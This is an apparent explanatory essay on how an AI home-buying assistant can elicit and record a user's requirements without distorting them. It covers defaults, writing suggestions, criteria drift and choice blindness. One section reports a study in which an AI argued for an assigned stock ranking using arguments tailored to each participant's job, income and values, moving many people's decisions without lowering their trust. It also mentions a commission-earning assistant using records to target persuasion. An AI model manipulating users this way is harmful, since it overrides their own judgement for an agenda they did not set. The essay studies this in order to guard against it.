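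To investigate how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Many of those interviewed accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with. One said that the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Their explanations included all three of the reasons Mara might have for leaving a box ticked:

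- Judging a finished sentence took less effort than writing one, and one participant described the suggestions as "more like a default".
- The polished prose made the assistant seem knowledgeable. One participant came to trust it so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.
- The suggestions raised topics, such as misinformation, that some writers said they would not have thought of.

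People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Even people who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal instead of what they had planned.

When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were 3.97 times as high, or 1.65 times as high counting only the text they wrote themselves. These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the person was writing. Someone already writing about addiction was more likely to get a suggestion about it. The comparison between the two versions of the assistant is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned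 to them. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive version wrote more about staying connected.

If Mara types "The house should have" and pauses, and an assistant adds "a modern kitchen and a garage", both may end up on her list. She might then change "modern" to "bright" and feel that the kitchen requirement is hers, although she had not been thinking about kitchens.

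### Arguments tailored to the person

An assistant that interviews Mara also learns a lot about her, which it can use to persuade her. Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026). They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks and explain their ranking. Each participant then discussed the stocks with an AI running on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own.

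For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, income, household and values. The facts about the stocks and the sequence of the argument stayed the same. This tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Separately, the AI matched its writing style to some participants' personalities, which had no reliable effect. With neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% still changed their ranking.

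Some people would probably have changed their ranking without any conversation, as the logistic rule predicts for close options. But most of the movement was towards the AI's ranking, with or without tailoring. Random changes would not have brought people closer to that ranking on average, because it was unrelated to their own.

People who got tailored arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. They also did not rate its replies detectably higher or say they were more likely to use it again. They did feel more influenced, averaging 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46, so they were at least partly aware of the influence. A company that checks only whether users trust its assistant could miss a large change in their decisions.

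Nobody in the experiment invested real money, and tailoring did not detectably affect another measure, how likely people said they were to invest in each stock. Those ratings shifted in favour of the AI's first choice over its last by 27.4 points without tailoring and 27.6 with it. Tailoring may have tipped close decisions more than it changed how people valued the stocks. That could still matter to Mara, who might be choosing between two houses she likes about equally. An assistant that knows she visits her father every Sunday could argue that the house with the garage will make those trips easier, and could make an equally personal argument for the other house.

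### Questions that steer how people judge

Some researchers deliberately influence people's answers to make them easier to interpret. Developers who train an AI on people's choices between pairs of outcomes use those choices to estimate a reward function, which scores each outcome. The estimate relies on a preference model, an assumption about how people get from those scores to a choice. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

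Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a preference model. In one of their examples, a car in a game loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a marker. Suppose the marker is five moves away. In one clip the car drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a score of −1. In another it drives three moves towards the marker, for a score of −3. The first clip is better by two points if people count the points so far. But the car can then finish with a total of at most 41 points, compared with 45 after the second clip, so the second is better by four points if people judge how well the car is driving.

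Under the logistic rule with a noise scale of one point, someone who counts points so far picks the first clip 88% of the time and someone who judges the driving picks it 2% of the time, even though both want the same thing from the game. A developer who mistakes one for the other could conclude that the person cares more about coins than about reaching the marker.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three remedies. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but developers can't do this in practice because they don't yet know the scores. Training people to judge in a particular way also worked well, but not when they had to apply the training to a new task, perhaps because this was too tiring. Rewording the question helped less consistently, with significant effects only for some models in some settings.

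They argue that these methods change how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. This is convincing for a game with a fixed table of points. Mara has no such table, and if an assistant trained her to judge every house by its resale value, she might start to care more about resale value.

Rewording the question is less intrusive. If the assistant asks which of two houses she prefers, she may think about moving in next month or about living there in ten years. The assistant can specify the time frame without hinting at an answer by asking, "Which would you rather be living in ten years from now?" Asking "Wouldn't the bigger one make more sense in the long run?" would steer her toward the bigger house. The assistant should also explain why it is asking about ten years, in case she expects to move again in three.

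### When a suggestion is useful information

One could object that a good suggestion improves the specification. Mara may not know that old sewer pipes can be expensive to replace. If the assistant suggests a sewer inspection and she agrees, she has learned something. An assistant that kept quiet to avoid influencing her would be doing a bad job. This fits McKenzie and Sher's view of defaults as advice.

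The objection is right about many suggestions, but it doesn't justify all of their influence. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, people knew that others had received the opposite default, yet their own default still affected their answers. Rahman and colleagues' AI could tailor an argument to a person's life for whichever ranking it had to defend. People may have learned something from seeing how a stock suited their circumstances, but if an assistant can make such a case for every option, its case for one of them is little reason to prefer that option.

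The assistant can often give information without suggesting an answer. It could tell Mara that replacing a sewer pipe might cost $10,000, that an inspection costs $300, and that some sellers prefer offers without an inspection. It could then ask what she wants to do. If it recommends an inspection, it should explain why and say whether it earns anything from the advice. Disclosure alone is not enough, though, because people in these experiments were still influenced when they knew about a default or noticed that an argument was personal.

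### Three ways to protect Mara's list

The assistant could start with an empty page and ask what the house must have before suggesting anything. Mara writes that it must be within 40 minutes of work, be close to her father's nursing home and need no major repairs. When she runs out of ideas, the assistant asks what annoyed her about her last two homes, and she adds that she wants a quiet street. The assistant mentions garages and sewer pipes only after that. Bhat and colleagues similarly recommend holding back suggestions in the text until the writer's direction is clear, and putting any that might change the topic in a sidebar.

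This lets her think of her own concerns first, but she can still be persuaded. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants ranked the stocks and gave their reasons before the AI said anything, yet most of those who heard tailored arguments changed their ranking. The main benefit may be that the assistant can compare her later list with her first one. An assistant that earns a commission could misuse the same record to see where she needs persuading.

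**Offering opposed suggestions.** Instead of ticking "garage", the assistant could show Mara two suggestions of similar length, with neither selected:

- "Require a garage. You would have a dry place for the car and some storage."
- "Don't require a garage. More houses would qualify, and some would cost less."

When the assistant offers a home buyer two alternative suggestions, neither looks like the expected answer, and each gives her reasons she might otherwise have missed. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives, and Rahman and colleagues recommend showing an unpersonalised case beside the personalised one, but neither team tested its proposal. Two suggestions about garages also make her think about garages. The assistant should therefore include "doesn't matter to me" as an option, and save this method for requirements that would rule out many houses or add a lot to the price.

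**Recording where each requirement came from.** Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023), in *Choices Influenced by Defaults*, provide some evidence that this matters. They assigned 1,706 people to play patients or their spouses. The patients completed an imaginary directive, with or without a comfort default, and both then decided what to do when the patient became seriously ill but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a grandchild. When a patient had chosen comfort, the odds that someone later overrode the choice were 1.5 times as high if comfort had been the default. Choices that went against the default were no more likely to be overridden. People were also less confident in choices made with a default, which may help to explain why defaults in real directives had no detectable effect on care. This evidence is preliminary, since it comes from a conference poster about an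 imagined illness. (Dan Ariely is one of its four authors.)

Labeling Mara's requirements only as "written" or "accepted" would miss some of the influence of suggestions, because people also write about topics that a suggestion has raised. The assistant needs at least one more label for requirements she wrote after seeing a suggestion. It should label requirements as she adds them, since people can fail to notice even that someone has replaced their recorded choice with another (choice blindness).

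| Requirement | Where it came from | What the assistant does before bidding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 40 minutes from work | Mara wrote it on the empty page | Applies it |
| Sewer inspection for older houses | She chose it after seeing the costs and the case against | Applies it, and tells her if a seller objects |
| Bright kitchen | She wrote it after the assistant suggested a modern kitchen | Asks what she would give up for it |
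| Garage | She left a ticked box as it was | Treats it as a wish until she confirms it |

To check whether she requires a garage, the assistant could ask, "If a house had everything else on your list but no garage, should I make an offer?" If she says yes, she would like a garage but doesn't require one, so the assistant should not reject a house for lacking one. Just showing her the box again isn't enough, because the effect of a default can carry over to a blank form.

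## Showing concrete examples before the specification is fixed

"A quiet street" was one of the vaguest requirements Mara wrote on the empty page. The assistant takes it to mean light traffic and shows her two houses on streets with fewer than 300 cars a day. She rejects both. The first backs onto a bar, and she can hear its terrace from the main bedroom at ten in the evening. The second is almost silent, but the street has no pavement or lamps, and she would have to walk home along it from the bus in winter. The assistant then shows her a house on a busy road, which she would buy even though it fails her rule. It costs $25,000 less than similar houses nearby, and its bedrooms are at the back.

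She learns from the bar what "quiet" has to cover, and from the unlit street that her list was missing a criterion. With the house on the busy road, she faces a trade-off she had not considered. She rewrites the rule: "I mustn't hear traffic, music or trains in the bedroom at night. The walk from the bus needs a pavement and street lights. A busy road is fine if it takes at least $20,000 off the price."

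If the assistant had shown her only houses that met her rule, she could have made it stricter but would have had no reason to relax it.

Concrete cases also help people who write rules for software. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), participants set rules about who should have access, then checked them against short invented scenarios. One participant had allowed "guests", but after a scenario about a friend of a friend, they narrowed this to "friends" and then to friends they had explicitly listed or approved. For some other participants, the scenarios only confirmed that the program had interpreted their rules as they intended.

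### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's standards as they judge concrete cases. They studied nine people who build products with language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks that would separate the model's good answers from its bad ones. They could write criteria, edit criteria that another model suggested, and grade answers with a thumbs up or down.

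They needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also needed to grade answers to find their criteria. Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, both in the same five people:

- **Added criteria.** Participants wanted a new criterion when they came across a new type of bad answer.
- **Reinterpreted criteria.** Two participants required every entity to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any answer with an exception. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

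Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them banned hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want the model to list Nike at all, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The software gave both a check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second.

Reinterpreting a criterion can mean settling for less. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so to fit what the model tended to produce. Similarly, if Mara sees ten old roofs in a row, she may start to call a roof "sound" if it will last another five years. She may have learned what her budget buys, or she may have got used to bad roofs. The assistant can ask whether she would still prefer a house that met her old standard at the same price.

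Early judgments can also influence later ones. To stay consistent with their previous grades, one participant twice failed an answer they did not think was bad. When Mara changes a rule, the assistant should therefore return to the houses she judged under the old one. She may have rejected a house on a busy road that she would now buy.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because participants kept adapting them to the answers they saw. They compare this to how courts never fully settle a legal standard as new cases come in. Their study was too short to test this. It also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes might have happened even without them.

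### Criteria before and after seeing examples

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recorded people's criteria before and after they saw examples. Their participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help with nutrition or mathematics. For each of three tasks, such as giving dietary advice for Crohn's disease, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good chatbot reply, then about 15 minutes reading three replies and adding or revising criteria.

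Both experts and lay users wrote about as many criteria in the second stage as in the first, but the experts' focus changed. The table shows the average number of criteria that dietitians wrote on some topics.

| Topic | Before seeing replies | After seeing replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fit with the individual | 2.2 | 1.0 |
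| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The second column counts only the criteria that the dietitians added or revised, so the lower numbers in the last two rows don't mean that they dropped any. They may have had little left to say about follow-up questions.

Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes. After a reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian ruled out both. Other criteria described something a reply had done. One reply began by explaining that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that replies should give such a verdict right away. Experts, lay users and five language models that did the same exercise all began to write criteria about features they had just seen.

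Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the change in people's criteria after reading example replies is real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. Their study could not distinguish between these explanations because everyone in a field read the same replies. The replies may have narrowed people's attention, or people may have recognised good features when they saw them. Giving two groups from the same field different replies would show how much their criteria depended on the examples.

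They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any replies, though they did not test whether this improves evaluations. Writing them first does at least preserve what people thought of on their own. The dietitians' first criteria included precise limits on added sugar, which they might have overlooked if they had started by reacting to a reply's layout.

### How much a few examples can teach a scorer

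*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a program that scores texts such as patient records and student essays. A language model compares texts in pairs and gives reasons for its choices. Attune turns these reasons into criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can then edit the criteria, change the rules or drag a text to a different score.

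In Chopra and colleagues' first study, 12 people used a simpler, chat-based tool and discovered their criteria gradually as they read the results. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes, and each scored three to eight texts by hand. Five of them added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children.

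After first checking the criteria, the experts rarely changed them again and spent most of their remaining time on how the criteria combined into scores. This may not mean that criteria settle quickly, because Attune had given the experts a ready-made list, and people often accept what is already filled in. Some were also reassured when a criterion they added applied to none of the texts. That showed only that the added criterion was irrelevant to those texts, and the list could still have been missing others.

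In a separate test without users, Chopra and colleagues compared what Attune gained from examples and from written rules. The table shows how often its scores matched the experts'.

| Task | No guidance | One example for each score | Written scoring rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of patients' injuries | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Persuasiveness of essays | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Relevance of products to a search | 56% | 57% | 62% |

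The rules came with the datasets, so they were probably better than what most people would write, and the researchers picked the examples at random. The results still suggest that Mara shouldn't expect an assistant to work out her rule from a handful of houses. She should use the houses to improve the rule and then write it down.

### When the person becomes harder to please

People can keep the same criteria but change how good something must be to meet them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. Participants did not know that the published idea would be repeated.

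The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were so noisy that a person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident the change was real. They found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

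Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea gained even more. When they subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The tuning therefore had no demonstrable benefit, though the test could easily have missed a small one because it relied on one noisy comparison per person and nearly half of the AI-generated ideas appeared in both rounds.

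*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a shift from a much larger dataset: 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The analysis included only models that stayed the same throughout. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

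Chen and colleagues think people raised their standards as they got used to better models. The data do not show what other models each voter had used, so this is an inference. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests any such effect builds slowly.

If the same is true of houses, a month of browsing renovated kitchens could lead Mara to reject a house she would have accepted in the first week, even if she would still rank any two houses the same way. The assistant can check for this by including two or three houses from the first week in later batches. If she now rejects them all, it should ask whether she has learned that better houses are available at her price. If better houses aren't available, her higher standard may leave her without a house.

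### Questions and cases from a language model

An assistant can invent useful example houses instead of waiting for them to come up for sale. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this approach with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). The tasks were to specify which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others spent five minutes with the language model GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

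These interviews led to better predictions than written instructions did in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, although the advantage was not statistically significant for the moral question. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often found them less demanding.

For email addresses, predictions based on a person's written instructions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Showing that participant a .edu address earlier would have revealed the omission before anyone relied on the rule.

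Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. On the new cases, people who had talked to GPT-4 gave much the same answers as those who had written instructions. This is reassuring, but as with order effects, individuals could have shifted in opposite directions without changing the average.

Later systems choose their questions more systematically. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that estimates how much each possible question would help it predict the answers it needs, asks the most useful one, and updates its estimates. It stops when no remaining question would help much. The question with the most uncertain answer is not always the most useful. For example, the assistant may think Mara is equally likely to prefer a red or a blue front door, but her answer won't help it choose a house. A question about trains at night could help it judge dozens of houses.

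*GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) combines this kind of question selection with a conversation about investments. In tests on simulated users, the system made better recommendations early in the conversation than the earlier methods it was compared with. Such tests are useful for checking whether a system can recover the preferences assigned to simulated users, but much less useful for finding out whether its questions would change a real person's preferences.

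The information an interview collects also depends on which model asks the questions. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how models' tendencies to seek certain kinds of information shape an interview. If one assistant keeps asking about schools and another about resale value, Mara could end up with two quite different specifications. Starting from her own list and letting her add topics would reduce this risk.

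### Choosing cases without letting them take over

Examples can bias a specification as well as inform it. If the first three houses Mara sees are all near bars, she may write detailed rules about nightlife and forget about trains. The order of the houses may matter too. But her list would also be biased without examples, because it would depend on whatever came to mind while she was writing. The assistant can at least choose houses that draw her attention to different things.

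| Cases | What they are good for | Main weakness | Example for Mara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | Checking that the rule works for most houses | They rarely reveal anything new | An ordinary terraced house near work |
| Borderline | Finding where a limit lies | Her answers may be unsteady, and rare problems may get too much attention | A house where she can just hear trains |
| Varied | Finding missing criteria | There are few cases of each kind, so exact limits stay unclear | A flat above a shop, a new house and an old cottage |

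Borderline cases seem the most informative because the assistant cannot predict her answer. But under the logistic choice rule, she is also most likely to answer these cases differently next time, so the assistant shouldn't move a limit because of her answer about one borderline house. It could show her several houses with slightly more and slightly less train noise, then ask her to state the limit in words.

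Several studies support showing people varied and borderline cases, mostly based on what participants said. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people who labelled diverse and ambiguous examples found it easier to explain the boundaries of their criteria. They could also compare the results of their old and new instructions side by side. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), which tested a program that finds unusual cases for people writing labelling guidelines, 90% of participants said it might help them discover cases they didn't know about, but 40% worried that it could miss some. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners as they refined criteria for judging AI-generated text, and recommends showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too specific.

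There is less evidence that one way of choosing cases leads to better predictions than another. In simulations, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between picking cases at random, picking the most uncertain ones and picking a varied set. A mixture makes sense for Mara because she needs to find missing criteria and set limits. The assistant might start with four varied houses, add three borderline ones for each important limit, and include a few typical houses to check that the rule hasn't become too strict.

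### Write first, then judge, then test

Mara should write her criteria before seeing any houses, then judge a mixed set of houses and revise the criteria. The assistant should keep both versions and note which house prompted each change. Before relying on the revised criteria, it should test them on houses she has not yet judged. Recently sold houses are convenient because there are plenty of them and she won't feel pressure to bid.

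She should judge each house before learning what the rule would do, so that its verdict doesn't become a suggestion. Suppose she looks at 20 houses, with these invented results:

| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara would buy | 7 | 1 |
| Mara would refuse | 2 | 10 |

Shankar and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. Coverage is the share of bad cases that the checks catch, here 10 out of 12 (83%). The false failure rate is the share of good cases that the checks wrongly reject, here 1 out of 8 (13%). When reviewing results, all but one of the study's participants concentrated on rejected answers. This can show that a rule is too strict, but it misses bad cases that the rule lets through. The two missed here matter most to Mara, because the assistant could have made binding offers on houses she doesn't want.

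Even if the rule had matched all 20 of her verdicts, it could still be wrong about as many as 14% of similar houses (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). So a test on 20 houses can catch a bad rule but can't prove that a rule is safe. If Mara changes the rule because of its three mistakes, the assistant needs new houses for the next test, because she will have fitted the revised rule to these.

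## Reading answers back and inviting corrections

By now the assistant has a page of limits, and Mara has rewritten several of them. Some may be wrong because she clicked the wrong box or the assistant misunderstood her. The assistant can check by reading the record back and asking her whether it is right, as a waiter does with an order. This only works if she notices the mistakes, and psychologists have found that people often don't.

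### Choices swapped by sleight of hand

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion were counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

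Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices as confidently, and in as much detail, as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

People may not care much which stranger's photograph they get. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions instead. They had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 statements, then read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden paper slip had reversed two statements, so someone who wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it. Participants accepted more than half of these reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Even when their original answer was at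 the end of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals. Those who noticed assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### Swapped replies on a review page

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in the kind of work companies use to train language models. Fifty people each picked the better AI reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

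The swaps were hard to spot because the page left out the labels A and B and did not show the two replies side by side, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mara would miss an error in her own limits, but it does show that a badly designed review page can catch very few errors.

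People's reasons pointed to more of the swaps than their objections did. In 34.5% of the swaps, people did not object to the swapped reply but gave reasons that matched the one they had originally chosen. In another 21%, their reasons matched the swapped reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. Anyone who compared the reasons with the recorded reply could have flagged the 34.5% as well as the 9% that people reported. This estimate is optimistic because the language models that sorted the reasons could see both replies, and such a check would also raise some false alarms. An assistant could similarly ask Mara why she set a limit and check whether her reason fits what it recorded.

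### When people adopt the false record

An unnoticed error can change what a person wants. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then had them choose from the same pairs again without any tricks. People chose the same face both times in 93.3% of ordinary pairs, but in only 56.6% of the pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photographs. When they had missed the swap, they chose the same face 43.8% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had first rejected.

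People probably miss more swaps when they have only a slight preference, and they might have changed those choices anyway. That could explain some of the 43.8%. It cannot explain the fall from 93.3% to 56.6%, because that comparison includes the swaps people noticed, and the experimenters decided which pairs to swap.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments most like a review screen. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Each answer had a "change" button. Half the participants only confirmed their answers, while the others also explained them.

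| | First experiment (140 people) | Second experiment (232 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered answers corrected by people who only confirmed | 43.6% | 45.7% |
| Altered answers corrected by people who also explained | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Accepted false answers that people still agreed with a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers that had changed sides a week later | 12% | 17% |

In the first experiment, people were more likely to correct an altered answer if their original answer had been both extreme and confident. In the second, extremity and confidence each predicted correction. A review should therefore work better for Mara's commute, which she knows well, than for the age of the boiler, which she has hardly thought about.

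People who were asked to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the errors, although the difference was not statistically reliable. But when they accepted a false answer, explaining it moved their opinion further. In the combined results, people who had only confirmed a false answer shifted by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had also explained it shifted by about 30. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. The assistant should therefore ask Mara for her reasons before it shows her the record, so that she doesn't defend a mistake in it.

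It is less clear how far such changes carry over into other decisions. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that people in a Swedish election survey noticed no more than 22% of altered answers, and that their voting intentions shifted afterwards. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports no such shift in Argentina, but people there were less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change. If Mara seems unsure about a limit she set firmly last week, the assistant has a reason to check it.

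### Old instructions, 22 months later

Unlike these experiments, which used false records, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed people what they had actually written. In 2023, the participants had written instructions for how an AI should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them saw their instructions again, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues then invited them to edit the text until it represented their preferences, and 46.8% made changes.

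Only 42 people had not agreed that their old text represented them, so at least 206 of the 248 who edited it had just said that it did. A yes-or-no question alone would have missed the changes those people made.

Kirk and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and one person's edits could belong to several. Some people deleted or replaced a rule, added exceptions to it, or made it depend on the situation. Others added limits on what the AI should do, or requests about accuracy, tone, personalised help or the form of its answers. One type covered changes that kept the meaning, such as corrected spelling or rephrased sentences. The edits were small, averaging 121 characters among those who made any. The share of people who edited is therefore higher than the share who changed their minds.

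The 92% may overstate how stable their preferences were. Everyone saw their old text before answering and was told they did not have to edit it if it still fitted. Keeping the text was the easiest option, like leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, and people may also have wanted to stay consistent with what they had written. Over the same period, the share who used AI daily rose from 5% to 32%, so some might have written quite different instructions if they had started from a blank page.

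### Why a high confirmation rate is weak evidence

Suppose a company reads one limit back to each of 1,000 buyers. Buyers confirm 99% of the correct limits and, like Wu's participants, fail to object to 91% of the wrong ones. The table shows how many buyers would confirm.

| Wrong limits among the 1,000 | Buyers who confirm |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 98.2% |
| 500 | 95.0% |

The company would still see a confirmation rate of 95% if half of the records were wrong. If 10% of limits are wrong, a buyer's confirmation raises the chance that her limit is right from 90% to only 90.7%. If buyers caught 45% of the errors, about the share that participants caught in Strandberg and colleagues' study when they only confirmed their answers, the chance would rise to 94.2%. In a study of choices about kidney patients, people went back from a confirmation window in fewer than 2% of trials, which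 could mean that they made few errors or that they overlooked many.

The company would learn more by planting errors in volunteers' records and counting how many they catch. It should count only up to each volunteer's first catch, because people become suspicious once they notice a swap, as Johansson and colleagues point out. It must tell the volunteers afterwards which answers were false, and it should never plant errors in the record of a buyer whose assistant can make offers.

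### Four forms of review

The assistant can choose between several forms of review. None of these studies compared them all, so the table relies partly on inference.

| Form | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no confirmation | Obvious errors in limits Mara is sure about | Errors she would have to look for |
| Editable text | Missing exceptions, outdated rules and unclear wording | Errors in a sentence that reads well |
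| The two original options side by side | A wrong click or a swapped choice | Requirements that neither option brings to mind |
| A fresh answer before she sees the old one | Recording errors and changes of mind, even if she has forgotten her first answer | Influences that affect both answers in the same way |

Showing the original options side by side, which Wu's page didn't do, lets Mara compare the two houses again instead of trying to remember which one she picked. If the screen marks one as her choice, she may just go along with it, so the assistant should have her choose again before showing what she picked earlier.

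A fresh answer lets the assistant find the discrepancy itself instead of relying on Mara to notice it. But it can also raise false alarms, because random error alone can change the answer of someone with a fairly clear preference. If the assistant has recorded the opposite of what such a person chose, a fresh answer will expose the error about four times in five, but it would also contradict a correct record about one time in five. The assistant should therefore ask Mara about a mismatch instead of overwriting the old answer with the new one.

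All four forms can fail when the assistant accurately records an answer that was already biased. If a slider that started at $550,000 raised Mara's maximum, she will recognise the figure as her own and confirm it. Asking again may help, but only if the slider is gone and its influence has worn off.

### A review screen for Mara

Suppose Mara decided that the assistant may drop the inspection condition for houses built since 2000 but must keep it for older ones, and the assistant recorded the reverse. It would then make binding offers without an inspection on the houses most likely to have old wiring and sewer pipes.

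The simplest review screen would list three limits above a button marked "All correct":

- Offer up to $480,000.
- Accept a commute of up to 40 minutes.
- The inspection condition may be dropped for houses built before 2000.

The first two are right, and she remembers discussing the subject of the third, so she could easily press the button. If she could edit the text, she might change "may be dropped" to "can be left out" and still overlook "before".

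A better screen would ask about each limit again before showing what the assistant had recorded, and would illustrate the rule with a specific house if it is easy to misread.

| Question on the screen | Mara's fresh answer | Recorded limit | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the most I may offer for a house that meets your requirements? | $475,000 | $480,000 | Shows her both figures and offers no more than $475,000 until she decides |
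| What is the longest commute you would accept? | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Keeps the limit |
| For a house built in 1930, should my offer depend on an inspection? | Yes | No | Shows her both answers and what she originally said, and makes no offers on older houses until she decides |

The small difference in price may be noise. The difference over the inspection is more serious, and Mara can settle it by looking at her original words: "You can skip the inspection if the house is fairly new." The assistant should present the two answers neutrally, because asking "Are you sure you want an inspection?" would suggest that her fresh answer was the mistake. It can then ask the same question about a house built in 2015 to check that it has understood the whole rule.

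Three questions take a minute or two, which is reasonable for limits that could cost her thousands of dollars. For her preference for a bright kitchen, a simple confirmation is enough.

Mara may assume the mistake was hers, as people did in the moral survey. The assistant should still find out how "since" became "before", because the same fault may have reversed other rules on her list.

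## Pointing out contradictions and letting the user resolve them

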